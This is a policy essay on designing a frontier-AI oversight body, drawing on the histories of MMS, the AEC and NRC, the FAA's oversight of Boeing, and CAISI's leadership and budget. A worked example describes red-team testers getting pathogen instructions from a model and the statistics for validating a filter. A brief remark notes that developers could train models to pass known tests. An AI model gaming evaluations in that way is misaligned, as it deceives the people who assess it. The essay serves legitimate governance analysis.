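The law also required MMS to make some inspections without warning. In 2000 about one in nine inspections of deepwater facilities was unannounced, but by 2009 only about one in 80 was, according to an analysis reported by the campaign group Oil Change International in *Offshore Safety Inspections Were Compromised*. If those figures are right, MMS increasingly neglected a legal duty for years and nobody made it comply.

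Mixed aims were only one cause of the failure. The commission also blamed industry, members of Congress and several administrations for resisting or failing to support stricter rules and better funding. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* also stresses the political and social pressure for more drilling that had built up before the spill. Politicians who wanted more oil would have pressed an agency responsible only for safety too, but its staff would have had a legal ground for resisting that MMS staff lacked.

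By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided MMS into three agencies, for leasing, safety and revenue (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, *Regulatory Reforms*). The commission's chairmen had gone further and asked Congress to put the safety agency's duties in a separate statute, so that an Interior Secretary could not remove them by reorganising the department (Graham and Reilly 2011, *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*).

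### When caution does harm

The NRC, which has no duty to promote nuclear power, has faced the opposite complaint, that it is too cautious. A regulator that takes the blame for accidents but not for plants that never get built has reason to keep asking for more studies. While those studies delay new plants, people keep burning coal, and the pollution kills some of them.

President Trump made this case in the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025). According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. The NRC has authorised far fewer since, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. In the order, Trump accuses the NRC of guarding against the most remote risks without enough regard for the downsides of such caution. He also criticises the assumption that every dose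 of radiation does some harm, because it can lead the NRC to require protection against radiation below natural levels.

The licensing count doesn't show how many reactors utilities applied to build, so it can't separate reactors the NRC delayed from reactors nobody wanted to pay for. Walker's history gives a better example of excess caution. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity that the AEC allowed in water and less than 1 percent of what it allowed in air. In 1971, with its critics gaining ground, the AEC tried to regain the public's trust by proposing to cut these limits by a factor of about a hundred, although most radiation experts thought the critics had greatly overstated the danger.

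Congress had already acted on the complaint with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include licensing in a manner that is "efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* quotes both versions. The old mission was to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". The new statement keeps the protection of health and safety but describes the means as "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

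Lawyers in the NRC's general counsel's office argued that the ADVANCE Act did not change the agency's legal duties. Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act* that an early draft would have added improving "the general welfare" to the mission, but Congress dropped the phrase. Senator Tom Carper, one of the act's sponsors, said that the NRC must continue to put safety first. On this reading, the NRC cannot license an unsafe reactor even if it would replace a coal plant.

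Critics wanted the NRC to weigh such benefits. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that thinks the NRC is too cautious, had proposed that it consider the harm to health and the climate that could result if it didn't license a reactor and a fossil fuel plant was used instead. Trump's order partly does this by directing the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power "in addition to" safety. It also describes the NRC's mission as facilitating nuclear power while ensuring safety. Like the AEC's mandate, it gives no rule for what to do when these two goals conflict.

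The order also shows that a rule is harder to undo when Congress writes it into law. It sets an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and would enforce it by capping the fees the NRC can charge. But the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and a later president can revoke it. Trump also wanted to shrink the expert panel that had warned about the Detroit reactor. Because Congress had written the panel into law in 1957, the order could cut it only to the minimum the statute requires.

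### A safety-first rule that counts delay

A mandate can put safety first and still take the harm of delay into account. The law would set a limit on the risk of catastrophic harm, and no benefit could justify exceeding it. Below that limit, the body would weigh the harm a model might do against the harm of making people wait for it. If any one of several safeguards would make a model safe enough, the body would have to accept the one that causes the least delay.

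A ceiling on risk makes the mandate more complicated, but if the body only weighs benefits against harms, a small error in its estimates can reverse the decision. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 200 lives a month, but it has a flaw that takes two months to fix and could let someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. Waiting for the fix would mean losing 400 lives, so it is worthwhile if the fix lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can measure that reduction closely enough to say whether it is 0.2 or 0.8 points. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and results carry unreported uncertainty. A manager under pressure could therefore choose whichever number gave the convenient answer. Legislators can set a ceiling before anyone knows which company it will hurt.

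This rule would have changed the Detroit decision. Vance could not have taken the delay to the breeder program into account until someone had answered the experts' question, though the AEC would have had to consider whether choosing a more remote site would resolve it sooner. The rule also addresses part of the complaint against the NRC. The NRC could not use coal pollution to justify approving an unsafe reactor, but it would have to treat that pollution as a reason not to spend another year on a minor question about a safe one.

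The rule answers the objection about needless delay fairly well, but legislators still have to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. A ceiling close to zero would bring back the excess caution, and a high one would make "safety first" an empty phrase. The harm from delay is also easy to exaggerate. If an older model already helps doctors save 150 of those 200 lives, each month of delay loses only 50. The mandate should exclude the developer's lost sales, which are not a harm to the public.

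### How wide the scope should be

Thomas would limit an AI body to catastrophic risks. A Council on Foreign Relations paper argues that the public is unlikely to trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. It calls for protected funding for assessing how models affect rights.

The AEC's experience supports part of their argument. Nuclear plants discharged warm water that could harm fish, and in the 1960s critics asked the AEC to regulate it. The AEC replied that it had authority only over radiation. The Justice Department and the courts agreed, but the refusal still helped turn environmentalists against nuclear power. The AEC opposed bills to widen its authority unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared nuclear power would lose business to them. Congress eventually passed a law that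 covered nuclear plants and most fossil fuel plants.

AI systems far below the frontier can also harm privacy or jobs, so a privacy law that covers every company will usually do more good than a privacy test for a dozen frontier models. A broad mandate also mixes aims again. A body that must protect jobs and prevent catastrophes might approve a dangerous model because it would create work, or neglect rare disasters because complaints about hiring software arrive every day. The commission thought that MMS's goals had become confused because it combined several responsibilities that called for different skills.

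I would be a mistake, though, to let a narrow body look away from everything else.

The best compromise is to let the body block a release only for catastrophic risk, but require it to report a wider range of harms. If its testers found that a model leaked medical records, for example, the body would have to tell the privacy regulator within a fixed number of days. If no regulator had the authority to act on a harm, the body would have to report that gap to the legislature publicly.

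Outsiders also need a way to hold the body to duties it finds inconvenient. A law that took effect in 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC, already short of staff, planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to consider environmental issues at a hearing only if someone raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act", and the AEC changed its policy. The environmentalists won because Congress had imposed a duty and a court would hear their case.

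### Two clauses and one failed test

A legislature in a hurry might write something like this:

> The Authority shall promote the safe development of frontier AI and the competitiveness of the national AI industry. It may delay a model's release where it considers this appropriate.

A stronger version is longer:

> The Authority's primary aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, meaning harm that could kill 1,000 or more people or leave people unable to shut a model down. It must prohibit the release of a model until the developer shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below the published threshold. In applying this test, it must disregard the developer's revenue and the industry's competitiveness. Where several safeguards would satisfy the test, it must accept the one that least delays beneficial use. It must decide within 14 days of receiving the evidence and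 publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If it misses the deadline, the prohibition continues. The developer, a state attorney general or a public-interest group may ask a court to order the Authority to perform any of these duties.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday. A $2 billion contract depends on the date, and a rival will release a similar model two weeks later. On the Thursday before the release, testers posing as novices get usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen in 6 of 200 attempts, above the published threshold of 1 in 200. By Friday the developer's engineers have written a filter that they believe will block such answers.

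Under the weak clause, the director of the Authority may delay the release or allow it, and can defend either choice. The easiest course is to copy the Detroit permit and approve the release on condition that the developer tests the filter afterwards. That would be more dangerous than it was in Detroit, because customers can use an AI model within minutes of its release, whereas the Detroit company still needed a second license before it could run the reactor.

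Under the strong clause, the director must prohibit Monday's release, regardless of the contract or the rival. But the director must also look for the quickest safe way forward, which is probably to test the filter at once. Another 200 failed attempts to get the instructions would not be enough, because a model that gave them in 1 attempt out of 100, twice the permitted rate, would still pass that test about 13 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 200 takes about 600 attempts without a success, assuming that the attempts are independent and the testers are as resourceful as real attackers.

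If the filter passes, the model might come out a week or two late. If the developer can switch off the model's biology functions and that version passes sooner, the director must allow its release first. If the Authority does not act on the results, the developer can ask a court to order a decision. The court would rule only on whether the Authority had done what the law requires, not on the biology.

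Some officials would object that a delay under paragraph 3 might let a hostile state take the lead. Legislators who share that worry could let the head of government override a prohibition through a signed public order that gives reasons. An elected politician would then make the decision to run the risk, rather than a safety director who had been hurriedly persuaded to allow it.

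## Appoint and keep competent management

Under the strong clause, the director has 14 days to judge whether a developer's new filter works. That takes staff who can attack a model hundreds of times in a few days and tell a real weakness from a broken test. Worley wanted the body to be well managed, but any founder can promise that, so a designer has to set management requirements that outsiders can check.

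### What to require

The body's leadership must include someone who can tell whether a test result means what it seems to mean. A model may fail a hacking test because it can't hack, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because the question had no right answer. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find such errors. The law can require that either the director or the chief scientist has led evaluations of frontier models. A director who overrules the chief scientist about a test should publish the reasons.

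A director whom a minister can dismiss at any time will struggle to block a release that the minister wants. A fixed term of perhaps five years, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect of duty, removes much of that pressure. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* probably prevents Congress from giving the head of an agency this protection. Congress could still try to make dismissal slower and more public, for example by requiring the president to send it written reasons 30 days in advance.

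The budget should cover several years. With a yearly budget, a legislature can punish an unpopular decision within months, and few specialists will leave a secure job for one that may soon lose its funding.

Governments find it hardest to compete on pay. IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. That is about a fifth of the $1 million that Thomas says a good AI engineer costs. Special federal pay rules allow somewhat more for senior researchers, but still far less than $1 million. The government could afford to close the gap for a small group. Paying 15 lead evaluators $1 million each would add about $12 million in salaries to the $84 million a year that IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI needs. Getting Congress to allow such salaries would be harder, as Thomas warned.

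The body also needs enough computing power to run its own tests instead of accepting the developer's results. IFP budgets 8 percent of staff and overhead costs for this, or a little under $6 million a year for a fully equipped CAISI. That may be too low. IFP notes that testers have to try many combinations of tools and instructions to find the most a model can do, and each attempt uses computing time.

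Finally, the body should publish a record of both the speed and the accuracy of its decisions, because a director can meet any deadline by testing less. Suppose it judges 20 models in a year and meets the deadline for 19. An outside team could repeat four of the evaluations, chosen at random, without knowing the original results. Disagreement on two of the four would be alarming, even in so small a sample.

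### CAISI in 2025 and 2026

CAISI has met few of these requirements. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025 after a year in the post, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

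In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the new name as a shift away from "safety" and toward rapid development. The office kept its testing work, but the Department of Commerce told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore had to look for dangers in American models while defending their makers abroad, a milder form of the conflict that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. By the end of September 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

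In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. He lasted four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce official instead said that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still going through onboarding, and did not fault his ability.

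His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He was an experienced manager of science but not a specialist in frontier models. He resigned in July after about three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. In April, however, the department had announced him as "the next Director". Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that some believed CAISI had been losing influence in an administration struggle over who should lead on AI. Arvind Raman took over as acting head three weeks after becoming NIST's director.

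The office's budget has been steadier than its leadership, but it has stayed small. Congress gave the office $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 if the office spent nothing on computing or contractors. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the $10 million at about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which implies that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year.

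| Annual amount | What it would pay for, or who proposed it |
|---|---|
| $20 million | CAISI under a House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte |
| $26 million | IFP's limited CAISI, with basic tests and little else |
| $27 million | The White House's request for CAISI for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped CAISI |
| About $100 million | What Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need |

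IFP based its estimates partly on conversations with evaluation organisations, which might gain from a larger budget. But its $84 million estimate is close to what Britain already spends, and the White House drew up its request before new models proved much better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier ones.

CAISI's staff have done a good deal with what they have. They had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's Fable 5 days before the Commerce Department forced the company to disable it, but the tests seem to have had little influence on that decision. Better pay would not have fixed that, because no official had a legal duty to consider the results.

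### Britain and the European Union

AISI can't compel developers either, but it has more than three times CAISI's staff and, according to Transformer, more influence across government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its leadership has been somewhat unsettled, since the government appointed an interim director in September 2025. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, so he brought technical experience gained outside the developers.

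Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that CAISI may have found fewer, but developers choose what to put in these reports, and CAISI's agreements with them provide for sharing results confidentially. CAISI may have found flaws that nobody has published.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and helps enforce the AI Act, a binding law. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the Act's operation depends on adequate institutional capacity and on coordination with national authorities. Legal power makes weak expertise more dangerous. An advisory office that misreads a test gives officials bad advice, but an enforcer that makes the same mistake may restrict a safe model or leave a dangerous one on the market. The AI Office must still compete for specialists,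 and EU staff rules limit what it can pay them.

Other governments seem to have the same difficulty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. The assessment uses public information, so it can overlook secret expertise and give credit for offices that exist mainly on paper. Still, it fits the American experience that a government can found an office much faster than it can staff one.

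### Where to find people who can judge the developers

Most people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them learned to do so at the companies that make them. A governance body that hires none of these people will struggle to understand the newest models, but if it hires them freely, its staff will be judging former colleagues and perhaps future employers.

Burns's appointment raised a legitimate concern because he had joined Anthropic in December 2024 and would have overseen tests of its models and its rivals'. Rules on conflicts of interest could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, and would have been better than removing him. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer still listed as CAISI's head of AI safety in July, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. If a government excludes people from one company it dislikes, former employees of that company's competitors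 may end up judging its models.

Developers could instead lend their staff to the body, as Thomas proposes. This is the quickest way to get current knowledge. But an engineer on loan will see rivals' unreleased models and then return to their employer, so they have good reason not to embarrass the company while they are away. The Council on Foreign Relations paper suggests that company staff build shared testing tools while independent institutions run the evaluations. That is a sensible limit, though engineers who build a test also learn how to train a model to pass it. Other agencies and universities can lend people without this commercial conflict. IFP regards such loans as a stopgap that could not staff even a limited CAISI.

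Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that he wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". A specialist who joins for two or three years arrives with recent experience and works only for the government during that time. A conflict of interest arises near the end, when the specialist starts looking for a job and the most likely employers are the developers. If everyone stays for two years, the body also has to replace about half its staff every year.

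Outside contractors can pay market salaries and hire quickly. CAISI already works with the evaluation group METR, the research institute RAND, Scale AI and several universities, according to slides from NIST (2026). But some contractors depend on developers for income or model access, and a body with no experts of its own can't tell good work from bad. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a more permanent arrangement, a federally funded research center sponsored by the Commerce Department. The center could be more flexible than a government office and retain knowledge between contracts, but Congress or the department would have to fund it.

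The Council on Foreign Relations paper also proposes making evaluation a profession with stable careers, so that people no longer take testing jobs as a step toward working for a developer. Career evaluators would remember why earlier tests failed and would have less reason to please a company. But their knowledge could become outdated within a year or two unless they kept working with the newest models.

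Scholarship-for-service schemes could supply some of these people. The government pays for a student's education, and the student then works for the government for an agreed period. The intelligence agencies already use such schemes to compete with private employers. The schemes are cheap and bring in people with no ties to a developer, but they are slow. A student who begins a two-year degree in 2027 will start work in 2029 and will then need some years on the job before being ready to run a testing program.

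A body that must begin soon should probably have a permanent core staff who design the tests and sign the results, along with specialists on temporary appointments who keep its expertise current. Contractors can repeat important tests and cover rare specialties such as pathogen design. Developers' staff should help with tools but should not take part in judging the results. Scholarships are worth starting at once because they take a long time to produce trained staff.

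### Signs of failing management

A long vacancy at the top is the easiest sign of poor management to see. In July 2026 the Commerce Department expected to name a new director of CAISI "in the coming weeks", but the office still had no permanent leader in November, as ABC News reported. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on September 30, listed all six teams as not hiring, though six months earlier NIST had asked its advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster. It is hard to believe that hiring had paused because the teams were full, since the office had seventeen assigned tasks and such a small budget.

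Confusion about who is in charge is another warning sign. The careers page describes the office as reporting directly to NIST's director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the office's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. According to ABC News, some people think the move could bring the office more prominence and money. It could also let political staff alter or bury a finding, and outsiders would not know whom to blame.

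Outsiders can see missed deadlines only if the body has deadlines and publishes them. Congress has not written CAISI's testing duties into law, so the office can be late without breaking the law.

An outsider can check whether a body copies its tests from developers by comparing its reports with theirs. Identical questions, settings and scores suggest that the body has added little. Some overlap is useful because it lets readers compare results, so the body should state which tests it designed itself. It should also keep some of those private so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

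Unexplained reversals are also a bad sign, though changing a decision because of new evidence is good management. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their complaint concerned the whole administration, so it is weaker evidence about CAISI's managers.

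A body that stops publishing makes all these signs harder to see. In June, the administration reportedly ordered CAISI to stop releasing its evaluations. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in the *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let it publish where possible. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, later asked Lutnick to justify the order and the leadership changes. NIST's publication list since June includes guidance and assessments of several Chinese models, but no new assessment of an American model, so outsiders can't check CAISI's recent work on the models that American developers are about to release.

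## Keep the body independent of the companies it oversees

A body with expert managers and a strict mandate can still end up serving the companies it oversees. This regulatory capture tends to come from dependence rather than bribery. A regulator usually needs something from its industry, such as money, board members, future jobs for its staff, information or help with its workload, and its managers soon learn which decisions would put that at risk.

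### Money, and who chooses the examiner

Suppose a voluntary AI body spends $84 million a year, IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI, and its largest member pays a third. If that member resigns, the body loses $28 million. Even without a threat, the managers know that reading an ambiguous test leniently keeps their testers employed. FINRA depends less on any single firm because it has thousands of members and membership is compulsory.

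The pressure grows when each company chooses its own examiner, as issuers of securities did before the 2008 crisis. If one credit rating agency seemed likely to give a mortgage security a poor grade, the bank selling it could hire another, so agencies lost business by being strict. The agencies gave the top grade, triple-A, to securities backed by risky home loans, and many of those borrowers then defaulted.

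In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026), chief executive Aidan Gomez partly blames the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 1975 it gave three agencies official status so that it could use their ratings in its capital rules, but it never published the criteria for joining them. Gomez says there were still only three 25 years later. He has an interest in blaming barriers to entry, because Cohere is outside the AI standards body that its larger rivals are planning. More agencies might not have helped, since as long as issuers choose and pay the agencies, each new one gives them another place to look for a good grade.

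It would be better if the company did not choose its own evaluator. All developers could pay into one fund for evaluations, and the body could assign each model to an evaluator at random, so that no evaluator would win more work by being lenient.

### Board seats and future jobs

A board typically hires the director and approves the budget, so companies that hold most of the seats can control the body through those decisions alone. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber industry representatives. The paper also reports a concern about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest shift over time and the board loses sight of the public's priorities.

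Suppose a board has seven public members and six from industry. If one of the seven, a retired professor, starts advising a fund that owns shares in a developer, members without industry ties are no longer a majority. A yearly check of every member's financial ties would catch this, but it would help only if someone outside the board, such as the supervising agency, can remove the professor.

A company can overpower even an independent board. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days and that board was replaced, as Caputo recounts in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. Directors of a voluntary AI body would be similarly weak if its largest members could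 threaten to leave.

Staff who expect their next job to be with a developer can favor the industry even if the board never tells them to. That expectation can also make them more thorough, because a thorough examiner is an impressive job candidate. But a developer will probably think better of an evaluator who finds a bug than of one who costs it a $2 billion contract.

### Information that only the company has

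An independent evaluator still needs access to the model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, developers currently grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may therefore find it harder to access the next model.

Outside evaluators usually send their test questions to the company's own servers, where the company can see them. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that developers almost never hand over a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that evaluators could run the tests elsewhere. Andrew Trask of OpenMined and 29 co-authors tested a method meant to keep both the questions and the model confidential. Their live trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, so it doesn't show that Google would allow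 the same for its strongest model.

The same dependence can arise inside a company. Under the rules that Caputo examined in 2024, OpenAI's chief executive appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group, who decided whether a danger found by the testing team was serious enough to bring to the board. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it relied on his appointees to tell it when something was wrong. A governance body that only reads developers' safety reports would depend on the companies it oversees in much the same way.

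### How the FAA let Boeing check its own aircraft

A regulator that lacks the staff or knowledge to check a company may let the company check itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new airliner design before passengers can fly on it, has done this for more than 50 years. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this arrangement failed.

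Some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, judge on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets its rules, while Boeing pays and supervises them. The FAA used to appoint such people itself, and they dealt regularly with one of its officials. Under a program that the FAA created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, Boeing appointed them, and Boeing managers passed information from them to the FAA. The FAA had fewer inquiries to handle, but a worried engineer now had to go through Boeing to reach it. In 2012, an FAA manager and a Boeing employee co-chaired the committee whose recommendations led the FAA to expand the program.

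About 1,500 Boeing employees held this role when the FAA certified the 737 MAX. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The FAA intended to delegate only low-risk or well-understood work. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first did not delegate the safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was new flight-control software, but it later delegated those too.

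Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement might have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

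In a November 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that they or anyone else at Boeing told the FAA.

In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated these two steps. After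 a test flight that June, an authorized representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues at Boeing discounted them, and the representative did not tell the FAA.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings, which made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on March 10, 2019, after another sensor gave false readings. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

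The committee's report blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributes to regulatory capture. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure". Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so some caution is warranted. But an international review commissioned by the FAA also found that the agency had too few experienced engineers and could not independently judge Boeing's work on MCAS.

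Boeing broke no rule by withholding much of this information from the FAA. It told the committee that it had no obligation to hand over the documents that recorded the 10-second response. A duty to answer a regulator's questions would not have helped much, because FAA engineers could not ask about a test they didn't know about.

Delegation seems to work tolerably well for parts that engineers have understood for decades. From 2010 to 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily, US airlines had only one passenger death. The FAA went wrong by extending delegation to something new that could crash the aircraft. Frontier models have few parts that anyone has understood for decades. An AI body could let developers repeat routine tests while it checks a sample of the results, but it should itself run any test that measures a new ability or could block a release.

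### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress was also partly responsible. As late as 2018, it told the FAA to make full use of its power to delegate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 repealed that instruction. The Act still lets company employees act for the FAA, but it makes it harder for their employers to control them.

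The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020) lists the changes. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new representative, and it can remove representatives at any time. Manufacturers may not stop them from talking to FAA staff, and supervisors who threaten or harass them face fines. Manufacturers must also disclose all safety-critical information to the FAA, airlines and pilots. These rules would have allowed a representative to call the FAA about the simulator test and barred Boeing from leaving MCAS out of the manual.

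The act also limits what the FAA can delegate. According to Senator Cantwell's office, the FAA must keep tasks involving safety-critical features, such as flight controls, until it has verified the assumptions about how people will react. This rule addresses the gap between the assumed reaction time of four seconds and the ten seconds a reaction could take.

Other provisions protect FAA staff from pressure within the agency. The FAA may not raise an employee's pay solely for meeting a certification deadline. If a manufacturer disputes a staff decision, the agency's leaders may discuss it with the company's executives outside the formal appeal only if they make the conversation public.

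The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* points out that the act leaves the basic framework in place. That was probably unavoidable, because an office of 45 people could not take over the work of 1,500. But the fines look weak, because hiding safety-critical information costs a manufacturer at most $1 million per violation, about what Boeing stood to lose on a single Southwest aircraft.

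### Comparing the remedies

A compulsory levy on developers is the best way to protect the body from financial pressure. The legislature sets the formula, a public agency collects the money, and the body receives it whatever it decides about any one model. Caputo gives the example of the Federal Reserve, which is funded by interest from government securities instead of yearly grants from Congress. If the levy is a percentage of developers' revenue, the body's budget rises when they sell more, so the legislature should fix the total and divide it among developers by size.

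Cooling-off periods address the conflicts of interest that arise when people move between a regulator and the companies it oversees, but their effect depends on the details. Under the 2020 act, someone who joins the FAA from a manufacturer may not oversee that company for a year. An FAA certification employee who leaves for a company they used to oversee may not represent it before the agency for two years. That stops former officials from selling their contacts, but they can still take the job, so the hope of getting one can still influence their decisions at the agency. An AI body could bar evaluators from joining a developer for a year after judging its models, and pay them while they wait. If five evaluators on $1 million a year left annually, this would cost $5 million a year, which is affordable. The ban would also put off some good candidates.

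Whistleblower channels help when the company holds the information. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, wrote to the general manager of the 737 program that production pressure was endangering safety. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told the manager the armed forces would halt production over such problems, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson's warnings were about the factory, not MCAS, so acting on them might not have prevented the crashes, but the case shows how easily a company can ignore an internal complaint.

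The 2020 act gave employees of aircraft manufacturers legal protection against retaliation for reporting safety problems. Staff at frontier developers need the same protection, a direct line to the body, and an exemption from any confidentiality agreement when they report to it. Even then, reporting depends on someone noticing the danger and being willing to risk their career.

The Council on Foreign Relations paper goes further and proposes dividing the work among separate organisations. One would write the standards that define "safe" and "tested", without any money from AI companies. Another, such as the engineering group MLCommons, would build shared testing tools, which the companies could pay for. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. For example, RAND could contribute expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could contribute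 expertise in civil rights.

Having separate organisations set standards, build tests and evaluate models makes it harder for one company to influence all three. A developer that pays for a testing tool would have no say over the score a model needs to pass. But the separation can also delay the response to a new danger. The evaluators may have to wait for the standards group to write a rule and for the engineers to build a test, while the developer's release date approaches. One organisation therefore needs the authority to order an emergency test.

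The paper is less clear about who would pay the evaluators. It proposes agreements in which companies commit money for several years and guarantee access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. That would be much better than granting access one release at a time, but the companies would still bargain over each renewal. A levy and a legal right of access would prevent that bargaining.

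An independent board majority is worth having alongside these measures, but it's the weakest remedy on its own. FAA officials did not work for Boeing but still approved the manual without knowing about the change to MCAS.

### Whether only industry can afford the work

Hassabis argues that funding for a standards body would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body needs top technical talent and a lot of computing power (The Straits Times). He is probably right that it would be expensive, but the industry can provide the money without controlling it, just as companies help fund the courts through corporation tax but don't choose the judges.

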